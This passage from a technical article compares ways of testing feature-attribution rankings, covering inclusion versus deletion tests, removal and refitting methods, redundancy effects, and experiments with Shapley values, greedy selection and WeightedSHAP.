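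When there are few features, a cleaner way to refit for local rankings is to train a separate model for every possible subset of features, each on all the training rows. The tester then predicts each test row with the model trained on that row's retained features. The inputs never contain a pattern of blanks, and the same models can be used for every attribution method. Twelve features require 4,096 models, which is feasible if the models are small, but twenty features require more than a million.

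### Testing the model or testing the data

Tests that keep the model fixed measure what that model uses, while refitting measures how well a model can learn to predict from the features that remain. The two can give very different results. Hooker and colleagues kept a random 10 percent of the pixels in each photograph from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and replaced the rest with the average colour. Their network classified 76.68 percent of the full photographs correctly but only about 0.5 percent of the altered ones. Networks trained from scratch on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53 percent.

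Since the pixels were random, this difference doesn't reflect the quality of a ranking. Neighbouring pixels are so similar that a tenth of them contain most of the information. Of the 76 points the original network lost, only about 13 reflect information that a retrained network couldn't recover. The other 63 come from showing the network a kind of image it had never been trained on. A test with so much error from distribution shift may be a poor measure of which pixels matter.

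Hooker and colleagues conclude that retraining is necessary, but acknowledge that the retrained network isn't the one the attribution was meant to explain. The difference matters in one of their experiments, which used generated data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. They tested a ranking that put the other 12 on top. When they removed those 12, the original model's accuracy fell quickly, while a refitted model lost no accuracy. They treat the original model's drop in accuracy as an error of the test.

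However, all 16 features in this dataset share a common source of noise. The original model, a least-squares fit, does use the 12 uninformative features, because putting weight on them helps cancel the noise in the other four. The refitted model can cancel the noise with the four informative features alone, so both results are correct but describe different models.

Refitting can also hide a model's mistakes. Take the earlier case in which X3 has no effect on the label but the model has learned a weight of 1.2 for it, and the label noise has variance 1. A refitted model with enough data learns to ignore X3. Summed over k, Inclusion MSE becomes:

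| Order | Fixed model, using g_S | Refitted on labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 4.63 | 3.19 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 6.26 | 3.38 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 11.31 | 6.99 |

With all three features, the refitted model's error is 1.00, which is just the noise, compared with 2.44 for the existing model. The right-hand column doesn't show that the existing model relies on X3. A bank trying to learn why its model rejects people could refit and get excellent scores for a ranking without finding the fault.

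The two approaches agree when the existing model is about as good as the data allow. Frye and colleagues trained a model to predict whether someone had taken LSD, using ten yes-or-no facts about drug use. The Shapley values they computed for that model using conditional averages agreed with those they computed from the accuracy of 1,024 separately trained models, one for each subset of the ten facts.

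#### Two meanings of "uses"

Even with a fixed model, an attribution can describe either the inputs that enter the model's calculation or the information that its output reflects. Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict whether people earn more than $50,000, then adjusted it to suppress its dependence on sex. The adjusted network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5 percent of people. The Shapley value for sex fell to zero with resampling, but it hardly changed with conditional averages because other features still carried much the same information.

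Frye and colleagues regard the zero as misleading, since the two networks treat people almost identically. Covert and colleagues are less one-sided, noting that conditional averages can make a feature look important even if the model doesn't use it in its calculation. They suggest other removal methods for users who care about the calculation. An auditor looking for discrimination by proxy needs conditional averages, while an engineer who wants to know whether a broken sensor will affect the output needs resampling.

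### When the removal method picks the winner

Many attribution methods also work by removing features, so a test can favour the method that removes them in the same way. Covert and colleagues showed this on 100 handwritten digits. They compared two sets of Shapley values, one computed by setting missing pixels to zero and the other with a surrogate. Then they kept the top-ranked pixels, measured the loss against the true label, and averaged it over the curve. They call this insertion, but it is an inclusion test because it measures error and lower is better.

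| How the test hides dropped pixels | Shapley values based on zeros | Shapley values based on a surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Sets them to zero | 0.134 | 0.347 |
| Uses a surrogate | 0.100 | 0.014 |
| Uses a model trained on labels with missing pixels | 0.054 | 0.015 |

The first explanation has less than half the second's loss when zeros replace the dropped features, but seven times the second's loss with the surrogate. The deletion scores reverse in the same way.

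Part of this is due to black pixels, which already have the value zero in these images. Setting them to zero changes nothing, so the zero-based explanation gives them no credit. But empty space can be informative, since the gap at the top of a 4 distinguishes it from a 9. The surrogate treats empty and hidden pixels differently, so explanations that include the gap score better with it.

The third row tests the explanations with a model that neither of them used, and its results agree with the surrogate's. This agreement is weaker support than it seems because both models estimate the same conditional distribution, so the third test also favours explanations based on that distribution. Covert and colleagues point out that this test measures the information in the pixels rather than faithfulness to the original model.

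The same problem affects the choice of filling value. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove that for a linear model, the optimal attribution method depends on the filling value. Setting a feature to zero changes the output by its weight times its value, so the best ranking uses that product. Adding random noise changes the output in proportion to the weight alone, so the best ranking ignores the feature's value, although neither ranking is wrong about the model.

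On a real image classifier, Picard and colleagues tried 11 fillings. The deletion rankings changed a lot from one filling to another, while the insertion rankings, which come from keeping the top-ranked pixels, were fairly stable. However, 80 percent of the insertion score came from images far outside the training distribution. Because insertion starts from an artificial image, they argue that it favors whichever method gets the network back to familiar images fastest. None of the existing fillings they tested both removed the information and kept the images realistic. With most of them, the network confidently predicted a class even when the filling covered the whole image.

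### Correcting a fixed model's bias

A fixed model's mistakes on incomplete inputs often lean towards one class, which researchers call missingness bias. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a classifier that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan but predicts "healthy" when they black out other parts of the scan, even though the tumour is still visible.

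They measure the bias by using the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare how often the model predicts each class with and without missing features. Zero means that the proportions don't change. If a model divides complete inputs evenly between two classes, a bias of 0.10 means that it divides inputs with missing features about 72 to 28.

Their correction, MCal, leaves the model unchanged and replaces its raw class scores z with Wz + b. They choose W and b so that the corrected prediction on an incomplete input matches the model's original prediction on the complete one. Fitting them takes seconds. Since the bias depends on how much is missing, they fit a separate correction for each share of missing features.

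MCal's correction reduced the bias from 0.102 to 0.00002 on one of three tabular datasets and from 0.170 to 0.009 on one of three image datasets. Retraining the model on incomplete inputs left a bias of about 0.006 on each of the three tabular datasets. Retraining did better than MCal on the brain scans, with a bias of 0.0007, and usually did better when MCal had to use the same correction regardless of what share of the features was missing.

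These results suggest that much of the distortion is superficial and easy to remove. But the measure covers only the overall class proportions, and a model can get those right while misclassifying many individual cases. Sridhar and colleagues also report that accuracy improved at every share of missing features.

MCal's bigger limitation for an inclusion test is that it applies the same correction to every retained set of a given size. In the three-feature example at k = 1, the mean-filled prediction from X1 should be multiplied by 1.9, while the prediction from X3 needs no correction. The best single multiplier for all three one-feature sets is about 1.52, which lowers the error for {1} from 2.44 to 1.77 but raises the error for {3} from 3.80 to 4.19. A shared correction can therefore reduce the average error and still be unfair to some rankings.

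### Which option to use

When a ranking is meant to explain an existing model's predictions, a surrogate trained on that model's outputs is usually the best choice. It handles local rankings, needs only one training run for all the methods being compared, and avoids most of the distribution shift. With few features and plenty of data, conditional imputation serves the same purpose without a second model to check.

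Resampling is better for finding which inputs the model's calculation depends on, as with the broken sensor. It is most trustworthy when the features are nearly independent. If they are strongly correlated, the tester should check some of the filled-in rows to see whether such cases could exist.

Refitting on labels suits decisions about which data to collect. A hospital choosing which five blood tests to keep ordering will train a new model on those five anyway, so it needs to know the refitted model's error. This works best with a global ranking, since the hospital has to choose the same five tests for everyone. For local rankings, a surrogate trained on labels with random masks takes less compute than keep-and-retrain, and it can't learn one method's pattern of blanks.

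Mean filling is reasonable for a first look, or when the tester can only query the model and must limit the number of queries. If the tester can see the class scores, a correction like MCal takes little extra work. Attributions that score close together under mean filling need a second test with another removal method, especially if one of them also replaces missing features with averages.

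## Why keeping and removing give different verdicts

Many papers report an inclusion test and a deletion test side by side and expect a good ranking to do well on both. Sarpong and Commey describe the usual standard, which is that a faithful attribution should make the prediction rise faster than a random order would as features are added, and fall faster as they are removed. If we apply this standard to the errors in the three-feature example, none of the six possible rankings meets it, because the two tests measure different things.

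### Removing from the top is keeping from the bottom

Let E(S) be the error when only the features in S are available, and let T_k be the top k features of a ranking σ. An inclusion test measures E(T_k), while a deletion test measures the error from the features that remain, E(N∖T_k). Those remaining features are the top d − k of the same ranking read backwards. For example, removing the top feature from the order 1, 3, 2 leaves features 3 and 2, which are the top two of the order 2, 3, 1. If we write I for the inclusion curve, D for the deletion curve and σ′ for the reversed ranking, then

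$$D_\sigma(k)=E(N\setminus T_k)=I_{\sigma'}(d-k)$$

Adding up over k gives

$$\sum_{k=1}^{d}D_\sigma(k)=\sum_{k=1}^{d}I_{\sigma'}(k)+E(\varnothing)-E(N)$$

The last two terms are the same for every ranking, so a ranking does well on deletion exactly when the reversed ranking does badly on inclusion. An inclusion test therefore measures whether the top features are enough on their own, while a deletion test measures whether the remaining features are enough without them. Kwon and Zou use this relation in their appendix to compute a deletion score by adding the least important features first.

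The relation holds only if both tests hide features in the same way and measure the same error. Petsiuk's tests hide features differently, since insertion starts from a blurred image and deletion replaces pixels with a constant. The tests can therefore disagree because of how they fill in hidden pixels, as well as because one adds pixels and the other removes them. Hama and colleagues discuss an extreme case, in which the deletion test moves towards an image that differs from the original in only a few pixels but gets a different class. The classification then appears to depend on a few pixels under deletion, but may appear to depend on many under insertion into a blurred background. Both results are correct because the tests compare the original with different images.

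#### Check which end goes first

Deletion can start from either end of the ranking. In 2015, Samek and colleagues distinguished removing the most relevant features first (MoRF) from removing the least relevant first (LeRF). LeRF keeps the top-ranked features longest, so it is an inclusion test run in reverse, starting from the full set of features. If the model is also retrained, LeRF becomes keep-and-retrain, as *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) points out.

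Some recent papers use "deletion" for this order. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) reports a "pixel deletion" test that removes the least relevant pixels first, so a higher curve is better. The paper's own method had the highest score on one image classifier, 68.1 against 61.9 for the runner-up. That method searches for a small set of pixels that preserves the model's output, which is what an inclusion test rewards. The result is weak evidence of how the method would do if the most relevant pixels were removed first.

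Møller and colleagues' formula for the deletion curve also removes the least relevant features first, then subtracts the result from 1. With the same filling, the areas under their insertion and deletion curves add up to 1, apart from a small term for the ends of the curve. A deletion score defined this way adds no information to the insertion score unless the two scores use different fillings.

| Name | What goes first | A good ranking gives |
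|---|---|---|
| Deletion (Petsiuk and colleagues) | Most relevant | Low class probability |
| MoRF (Samek and colleagues) | Most relevant | Low class score |
| ROAR (Hooker and colleagues) | Most relevant | Low accuracy after retraining |
| LeRF (Samek and colleagues) | Least relevant | High class score |
| Keep-and-retrain | Least relevant | High accuracy after retraining |
| "Pixel deletion" (Trędowicz and colleagues) | Least relevant | High class probability |

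### Sufficiency and sensitivity

Papers on classifiers often report the two tests at a single k, under the names sufficiency and sensitivity. Sridhar and colleagues define both for the class ŷ that the model predicts from the full input:

$$\text{Sufficiency}_k=f_{\hat y}(x)-f_{\hat y}(x_{T_k})$$

$$\text{Sensitivity}_k=f_{\hat y}(x)-f_{\hat y}(x_{N\setminus T_k})$$

Sufficiency is how much the predicted probability falls when only the top k features are kept, so lower is better despite the name. Sensitivity, also called comprehensiveness, is how much it falls when those features are removed, and a high value means that the prediction depended on them. According to *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020), both measures come from language processing, where researchers used them to judge rationales, the words in a text that supposedly justify a prediction.

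Suppose a model gives a film review a 0.90 probability of being positive, and the review contains both "superb" and "brilliant". "Superb" is enough for the prediction, since the probability is 0.85 when it is the only word left. Sufficiency is therefore 0.05, which is very good. But "superb" isn't necessary, because the probability is still 0.86 when it is removed and "brilliant" remains. Sensitivity is therefore only 0.04, which is very poor.

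A feature can also be necessary without being sufficient. *Interpreting Interpretations* (2020) gives the example of a photograph that a network classifies as an English springer, a breed of dog. The dog's body was necessary for this classification but might not have been enough on its own for the network to recognise a dog, while the head was sufficient.

Whether high sensitivity is good also depends on what is being judged. A high value is good for a ranking because it means the ranking has found features that matter. Sridhar and colleagues use the same formula to judge the model, and count a low value as good because it means the model is robust to missing inputs. An arrow beside "sensitivity" in a results table can therefore point up or down.

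### Deletion scores for the three-feature example

In the running example, X1 and X2 have a correlation of 0.9, and X3 is independent of both. The earlier table of errors contains the deletion scores. To score the Shapley order 1, 2, 3, we look up the error for {2, 3}, then {3}, then no features.

| Ranking | Order | Remove 1 | Remove 2 | Remove 3 | Deletion sum (higher is better) | Inclusion sum (lower is better) |
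|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 1, 2, 3 | 0.19 | 3.80 | 5.24 | 9.23 | 3.07 |
| Leave-one-out | 3, 1, 2 | 1.44 | 1.63 | 5.24 | 8.31 | 3.99 |
| Greedy | 1, 3, 2 | 0.19 | 1.63 | 5.24 | 7.06 | 1.82 |
| Average of all six orders | | 0.61 | 2.35 | 5.24 | 8.20 | 2.96 |

The greedy order is the best on inclusion and the worst on deletion. The Shapley order is the best on deletion but slightly worse than random on inclusion. The leave-one-out order is the worst on inclusion and slightly better than random on deletion. The other three orders are the same three with X1 and X2 swapped, and they get the same scores because those features are interchangeable here. So no ranking beats the random average on both tests.

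The two tests still conflict under absolute error. Leave-one-out is slightly ahead of Shapley on deletion, at 3.80 against 3.73, but again no order beats the average on both tests.

The deletion columns also show that no ranking is best at every k. If one feature is removed, removing X3 raises the error most, but if two are removed, removing X1 and X2 raises it most. The example therefore fails Møller and colleagues' condition for one ranking to be best at every k when features are removed, although it meets the condition when they are kept.

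### How redundancy causes the conflict

At each k, a ranking divides the features into the top k and the rest. If X1 is in one group and X2 in the other, both groups can predict the output fairly well. This lowers the error both when the tester keeps only the top k features, which is good for inclusion, and when the tester removes them, which is bad for deletion.

We can calculate the size of this effect. With no features, the error is 5.24. X1 alone cuts it by 3.61, and X2 and X3 together cut it by 5.05. These reductions add up to 8.66, although there was only 5.24 to remove, so 3.42 of the reduction is available from either group. In general, when the full set leaves no error, the overlap is

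$$O(S)=E(\varnothing)-E(S)-E(N\setminus S)$$

If we add a ranking's inclusion and deletion sums, we get

$$\sum_{k=1}^{d}\big[I(k)+D(k)\big]=d\,E(\varnothing)-\sum_{k=1}^{d}O(T_k)$$

In the example, a ranking's total is d times the starting error, or 15.72, minus 3.42 for each k at which the ranking separates the near-copies. The Shapley order separates them only at k = 1 and the leave-one-out order only at k = 2, so both totals are 12.30. Shapley does better than leave-one-out on both tests. The greedy order separates them at both k = 1 and k = 2, so its total is 8.88. These separations lower its inclusion error, but they also lower its deletion score.

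When several features are near-copies of one another, a ranking scores better on inclusion if it puts only one of them near the top, but better on deletion if it puts all of them there, because the error stays low until the last copy is removed.

In images, the same conflict depends on how the selected pixels are spread out. *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023) compares a scattered selection with one that covers the whole important area. The scattered pixels are enough to recognise the object, but so are the pixels between them, so the selection does well when the tester keeps it and badly when the tester removes it. Removing the selection that covers the whole area leaves nothing useful behind. The paper argues that such disagreements are inherent because features share information, whereas earlier work tried to fix them. The calculation above supports this, since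 the conflict arises there even with exact predictions and no distribution shift.

#### Methods treat copies differently

Attribution methods treat copied features differently, which affects their deletion scores. *MCIR* (2026) reports tests on several datasets with near-duplicate features added. TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for tree models, spread the score across the copies. Permutation importance, which shuffles one feature and measures how much worse the model gets, could fall while good substitutes remained. The paper's own method kept more of the score on one chosen original, though it can't tell identical copies apart without an extra rule.

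*TempShap* (2026) tests how redundancy affects deletion in models that forecast time series. It compares a Shapley-type ranking with leave-one-out by replacing the top-ranked parts of the input with averages and measuring how much performance drops. The Shapley-type ranking did better in all nine combinations of dataset and model. On a dataset where one feature dominated and redundancy was rare, all the methods nearly tied. In a separate experiment with two noisy copies of the same signal, the two ways of assigning credit became indistinguishable once the correlation between the copies fell to 0.20.

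These results fit the three-feature example, in which Shapley beats leave-one-out on deletion by 9.23 to 8.31. They don't show that a Shapley-type ranking gives a better short list, because a deletion test doesn't measure that.

#### When the two tests agree

Without redundancy, the conflict in the example disappears. If X1 and X2 were independent, the three features would contribute 1, 1 and 1.44 to the variance, and each would reduce the error by its own contribution, whichever other features were available. The overlap would always be zero, so the inclusion and deletion sums would add up to the same total for every order. The order 3, 1, 2 would then be best on both tests.

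The tests can also agree when features are correlated, if the tester measures the model's output instead of its error and replaces removed features with fixed values. Hama and colleagues show that, under these conditions, the area between the curve and a straight line joining its ends is the same for insertion and deletion, for any model that adds up a separate effect for each feature. Picard and colleagues prove that, for linear models, the attribution methods that are optimal for deletion are also optimal for insertion. With fixed values, X1 can't make up for the removal of X2, even though the two are nearly identical. The tests can still conflict when a model includes interactions between features.

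With mean filling, the two tests disagree again if error is measured as average squared error. The deletion sums for the example become 10.04 for Shapley, 9.12 for leave-one-out and 8.68 for greedy, so the greedy order is again last on deletion and first on inclusion. X1 and X2 usually move in the same direction, so when both are missing, the two gaps in the prediction usually add up, and the square of the combined gap is larger than the sum of the separate squares.

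### Combining the two scores

Some researchers combine the two tests into one score. In 2015, Samek and colleagues proposed the average gap between the least-relevant-first (LeRF) and most-relevant-first (MoRF) curves, and Møller and colleagues subtract the deletion area from the insertion area. When the tests measure error, the equivalent score is the deletion sum minus the inclusion sum, and higher is better.

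In the example, the combined score is 6.16 for Shapley, 5.24 for greedy and 4.32 for leave-one-out. A random order also averages 5.24, so the greedy ranking, which is the best possible for inclusion, scores no better than chance.

The relation between the two tests explains why. When the full set leaves no error, the combined score is

$$E(\varnothing)+\sum_{k=1}^{d}I_{\sigma'}(k)-\sum_{k=1}^{d}I_\sigma(k)$$

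A combined score measures how much worse a ranking gets when we reverse it. Reversing X1, X3, X2 gives X2, X3, X1, which is just as good because X2 can replace X1. The combined score therefore penalises a good short list for leaving another good short list at the bottom of the ranking. It is reasonable for someone who wants all the relevant features at the top, but it can't replace an inclusion score for someone who wants a few features that are sufficient.

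### Experiments that ran both tests

Kwon and Zou's method, WeightedSHAP, lets them choose how much weight to give marginal contributions at each set size. In their main experiments, they chose the weights to minimise recovery error. For the deletion test in the appendix, which they call exclusion, they chose the weights again to maximise the error after removing the top-ranked features.

With these separate weights, WeightedSHAP beat the Shapley value and another method in most settings. But the inclusion and exclusion plots show different WeightedSHAP attributions, each tuned for its own test. Kwon and Zou conclude that no single attribution method works well on both tests in every case and that the best choice depends on the task. They don't report how the weights tuned for inclusion do on exclusion, so their experiment doesn't measure how much a user would lose by choosing the wrong weights.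 The three-feature example shows that the loss can be large, because the order that does best on inclusion has the lowest deletion score.

The FastSHAP experiments are more encouraging. Jethani and colleagues ranked the squares of a 14 by 14 grid on each image and measured agreement with the original model's class under both inclusion and exclusion. They used the same evaluation model for both tests, so different fillings can't explain any disagreement between them. The table gives the areas under the curves for five of their eight methods on two image collections, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. Higher is better for inclusion and lower is better for exclusion.

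| Method | CIFAR-10 inclusion | CIFAR-10 exclusion | Imagenette inclusion | Imagenette exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| KernelSHAP-S | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| GradCAM | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.69 |

FastSHAP had the best exclusion score on both collections, although on Imagenette its score was too close to separate from that of GradCAM, a gradient-based method. On inclusion, FastSHAP came second on Imagenette and was within the margin of error of second place on CIFAR-10. Jethani and colleagues call it the only method to excel at both tests, and they found a similar ranking when they measured the log-odds of the predicted class instead of agreement. One method can therefore do well on both tests with real images.

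FastSHAP and KernelSHAP-S estimate the same Shapley values using the same kind of surrogate, so their different results must come from how they estimate them. FastSHAP trains a network to produce the values for any image, while KernelSHAP-S estimates them separately for each image from a limited number of samples. Jethani and colleagues describe the KernelSHAP maps as noisy and find the high inclusion score of KernelSHAP-S surprising. A likely explanation is that noise scatters the top-ranked squares across the image. Scattered squares share less information, which improves the inclusion score, but they leave informative neighbours behind, which worsens the exclusion score. Nobody has tested this explanation on these maps, but if it is right, a method could do better on an inclusion test by estimating its scores less accurately.

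### Which test fits which use

An inclusion test, which measures recovery error, suits someone who needs a short summary that is enough to reproduce a prediction. For example, a doctor who will read only three reasons for a risk score gains little if two of them are nearly the same blood measurement.

Inclusion also suits choosing features for a smaller model, though here it involves refitting the model and measuring error against the true labels. Deciding which single feature to stop collecting is part of the same problem, since it means keeping the other d − 1 features.

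A deletion test suits someone who needs to find every feature a model could use to make a prediction. Suppose a bank wants to know whether its model can still infer an applicant's ethnicity after the bank removes postcode from the data. A short list of features that is enough for the prediction might include postcode but omit others that carry the same information. A good ranking for this purpose puts all of them near the top, so that removing them together leaves the model without a substitute. Substitutes can appear in the error curve as a small rise followed by a large one. In the Shapley order, removing X1 raises the error to only 0.19, but removing X2 as well raises it to 3.80, a sign that X2 was substituting for X1.

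A single ranking may still not be enough for such an audit, because it doesn't show which features can replace which. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) describes an alternative for classifiers that can be written as logical formulas. Darwiche and Hirth developed efficient algorithms that find every minimal set of feature values sufficient for a decision, and used them to detect whether a classifier depends on protected features such as sex. For larger models, an auditor can approximate this by removing the first sufficient set and looking for another among the remaining features.

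## Which rankings score well, and what the score ignores

An inclusion test favours rankings whose top k features predict well together. Finding the k features that do this best is an old problem in statistics called subset selection. With E(S) again standing for the error when only the features in S are available, the best set of size k is

$$S_k^*=\arg\min_{|S|=k}E(S)$$

Thirty features can form about 30 million sets of ten. *Scalable Greedy Feature Selection via Weak Submodularity* (2017) notes that finding the best set is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

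### Two features that only work together

Suppose X1, X2 and X3 are independent, each is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the model is f = X1X2 + 0.5 X3. The product X1X2 is 1 if the first two features match and −1 if they don't. Knowing X1 alone doesn't help predict the product, since X2 is equally likely to match or not. Keeping one of these two features without the other therefore doesn't reduce the error, but keeping both removes most of it.

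| Retained set | Remaining squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 1.25 |
| {1} or {2} | 1.25 |
| {3} | 1.00 |
| {1, 2} | 0.25 |
| {1, 3} or {2, 3} | 1.00 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 0 |

The best single feature is X3, but the best pair is X1 and X2, so the best sets aren't nested. This violates Møller and colleagues' condition for one ranking to be best at every k. Choosing the best set separately at each k would give a total error of 1.25, but no ranking gets below 1.50.

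| Ranking | Order | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 1, 2, 3 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.50 |
| Greedy | 3, 1, 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Average of all six orders | | 1.17 | 0.75 | 0 | 1.92 |

Greedy selection was the best possible ranking in the earlier three-feature example, but here it does worse than a random order. It takes X3 first because neither X1 nor X2 helps alone, so it doesn't include both until k = 3. X1 cuts the error by 1 in the orders where X2 is already present and by 0 in the rest, so its Shapley value is 0.50. X2 also gets 0.50, and X3 gets 0.25.

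These are Shapley values of the error. Many people instead compute local Shapley values of the output and average their magnitudes. In this example, every feature has a local value of 0.5 or −0.5 in every case, so all three tie and the result depends on how the tester breaks ties. Two rankings both called "Shapley" can therefore get different scores.

Greedy selection can fail in linear models too. One example is f = X1 − X2 + 0.2 X3, where X1 and X2 have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, as this year's and last year's sales might. X1 and X2 affect f only through their difference, which neither predicts well alone. Greedy selection again starts with X3, and its total error is 0.39, compared with 0.27 for the order 1, 2, 3.

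#### When greedy selection is safe

Greedy selection works well when features have diminishing returns, meaning that each feature helps less when more are already included. This property is called submodularity. If it holds and adding features never increases the error, the greedy set of size k achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the improvement of the best set of size k.

*Submodular meets Spectral* (2011) extends this kind of guarantee to linear regression, where returns don't always diminish. The guarantee depends on the submodularity ratio, which compares what features add separately with what they add together. In the product example, X1 and X2 add 0 separately and 1 together, so their ratio is 0 and nothing is guaranteed. In the sales example, the two features add 0.01 each and 0.20 together, so their ratio is 0.1. *Submodularity in Statistics* (2015) also finds that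 forward selection can perform poorly when the fit is far from submodular.

Greedy can still give a good result when its guarantee is weak. According to *Guarantees for Greedy Maximization of Non-submodular Functions with Applications* (2017), the ratio is never below the smallest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix, which gets close to zero when some features nearly determine others. This lower bound is also 0.1 in the report's first three-feature example, but greedy finds the best set at every k.

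### When sorting by Shapley value is optimal

Hama and colleagues worked out how interactions affect the area under an insertion curve. Their test switches features one at a time from a baseline value to their actual value and adds up the model's outputs. For d features,

$$\mathrm{Area}=\sum_{u}\big(d-r(u)+1\big)\,\Delta_u$$

Here u runs over all groups of features, Δ_u is the part of the change in output that appears only when the whole group has switched, and r(u) is the rank of the group's last member. An interaction therefore starts to count when its last member enters. A good order puts all the members of a positive interaction early and at least one member of a negative interaction late.

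A model without interactions adds up the features' individual effects. These effects are also the features' Shapley values, and sorting by them gives the best order. Hama and colleagues prove that the Shapley order is still the best one if the model is an increasing function of such a sum. Logistic regression is an example, since it converts the sum into a probability.

The proof has two steps. If feature A has a larger effect on the sum than feature B, adding A to any group raises the output at least as much as adding B would, so A's Shapley value is at least as large. In any order where B comes just before A, swapping them changes only the point on the curve where one has been added and the other hasn't, and the swap can't lower that point. Repeating such swaps leads to the Shapley order without reducing the area. The same argument in reverse shows that the Shapley order gives the smallest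 area for deletion.

With other kinds of interaction the result fails, as their earlier example with three partly cancelling features showed.

#### The result doesn't carry over to error

This theorem is about the model's output, whereas an inclusion test measures error. The difference matters even for a model with no interactions at all. Suppose that a garden adds $50,000 to a house's price, a motorway takes off $30,000 and a damp cellar takes off $30,000, and that the three features are independent. The full prediction is then $10,000 below average. Sorting the Shapley values by magnitude puts the garden first:

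| Order | Predictions at k = 1, 2, 3, relative to the average ($000) | Sum of absolute errors |
|---|---|---|
| Garden, motorway, cellar | +50, +20, −10 | 90 |
| Motorway, garden, cellar | −30, +20, −10 | 50 |

The garden has the largest influence, but keeping only the garden gives a prediction that is 60 too high. Keeping only the motorway gives a much closer prediction because the motorway pushes the price in the same direction as the total effect. A local ranking can therefore describe every effect correctly and still have a high recovery error.

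Global rankings don't have this problem when the effects are additive and the features are independent, as in the earlier version of the three-feature example, which had no redundancy.

Hama and colleagues' results also depended on what they measured. On house prices in Bangalore, they scored each method by the area between its insertion curve and a straight line. Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, scored 0.628, and integrated gradients, a faster method based on the model's slopes, scored 0.572. A random order scored −0.020. But when they ran ROAR and measured the retrained model's loss, it rose in nearly a straight line for both methods, so removing the top-ranked features did about as much harm as removing the others. They suggest that either the methods had failed to find the important predictors for that task or the features could replace one another. The two tests differ in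 several ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of measuring loss, but it shows that a method with a high insertion score may not do well on another test.

### WeightedSHAP and the choice of weights

Kwon and Zou found failures like the one in the garden example and built their method, WeightedSHAP, to avoid them. In one setting, the model is f = 1.5 x1 + x2 and the features have a correlation of 0.6. If x1 = 1 and x2 = −2, the Shapley values are 2.7 and −3.2, so x2 ranks first. But keeping x2 gives a recovery error of 3.3, while keeping x1 gives 2.6. Kwon and Zou show that the range of inputs for which Shapley values rank the wrong feature first grows as the correlation rises.

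Let Δ_j(x_i) be the average marginal contribution of feature i when it joins j − 1 others. The Shapley value is the plain average of Δ_1 to Δ_d, and leave-one-out importance is Δ_d alone. WeightedSHAP uses

$$\phi_w(x_i)=\sum_{j=1}^{d}w_j\,\Delta_j(x_i),\qquad w_j\ge 0,\quad \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j=1$$

The user picks a measure of quality, and the method tries a list of candidate weights and keeps whichever does best. The main experiments used AUP, the area under the recovery error curve, and 13 candidates. These included Δ_1, Δ_d and the equal weights that give the Shapley value, while the others favoured small or large sets to varying degrees. The algorithm chooses separately for each test case, so the attributions for two houses can use different weights. Choosing the weights adds little computation, taking 0.18 seconds per case on one dataset compared with 20.7 seconds for estimating the contributions.

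#### The simulated data

Kwon and Zou first simulated 100 features with a correlation of 0.6 between every pair, and made the label depend on 20 of them. They fitted a linear model to 10,000 cases and tested the attributions on 100 more.

| Method | AUP | Estimation error |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1.65 | 6.16 |
| Last marginal contribution, Δ_d | 1.49 | 9.23 |
| WeightedSHAP | 0.77 | 7.90 |

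The paper's formula defines AUP as a sum over k, but these numbers are too small to be sums of 100 errors and are probably averages. Estimation error is how far the estimated scores were from the exact ones. With exact contributions, Δ_d gave a better order than the Shapley value, but it is the hardest contribution to estimate. WeightedSHAP is meant to keep most of the useful information in Δ_d with less of the noise.

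#### The real data

They then used four regression datasets (abalone, Boston housing, airfoil and white wine) and eight classification datasets, one of them simulated. As with airfoil earlier, they added artificial features to each real dataset to triple its number of features. Each artificial feature was a scaled sum of the real ones plus random noise. The model was a set of boosted decision trees, and the comparison methods were the Shapley value and MCI, another attribution method.

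WeightedSHAP had the lowest recovery error on all four regression datasets. It also had lower Inclusion MSE with fewer features. On the airfoil dataset, it reached 0.53 with ten features, and on a dataset of fraudulent card payments, it reached an AUC (a measure of how well a classifier separates two classes) of 0.995 with 14 features. The Shapley ranking never reached either level. On the additional classification datasets, WeightedSHAP's AUC was better than or similar to the Shapley value's.

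#### How much of the win was built in

WeightedSHAP can't do worse than the Shapley value on AUP because equal weights are among its candidates, as Kwon and Zou say. It also benefits from choosing the best of several rankings for each case, which lowers the average error even if none of the rankings is better than the others overall. Their recovery curves are therefore evidence only of the size of the improvement, not of whether there was one.

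Inclusion MSE is a better test because the method didn't use the labels to choose its weights. But it isn't independent of AUP. The formulas in the second section show that when the model is good, Inclusion MSE is roughly the noise plus the squared recovery error, so reducing either metric usually reduces the other.

Another concern is that the same surrogate supplied the contributions, helped to choose the weights and produced the predictions for the final score. It was trained on a tenth of each dataset, which is about 150 rows for airfoil and 50 for Boston housing. With the artificial features, the Boston surrogate had to handle any subset of 39 features after training on those 50 rows. A ranking chosen to suit such a surrogate may partly fit its mistakes. Choosing the weights with one surrogate and scoring them with another, trained on different rows, would show how much this matters.

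Kwon and Zou defend their method by arguing that researchers have no agreed measure of a good attribution, so an attribution should serve the user's purpose. This is reasonable for someone who wants a short list that reproduces a prediction. The method needs no label for the case it explains, so the user can apply it to new cases exactly as Kwon and Zou did in their experiments. The resulting list is good for that purpose, but it doesn't prove that the Shapley value describes the model badly.

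### Searching for the best ranking directly

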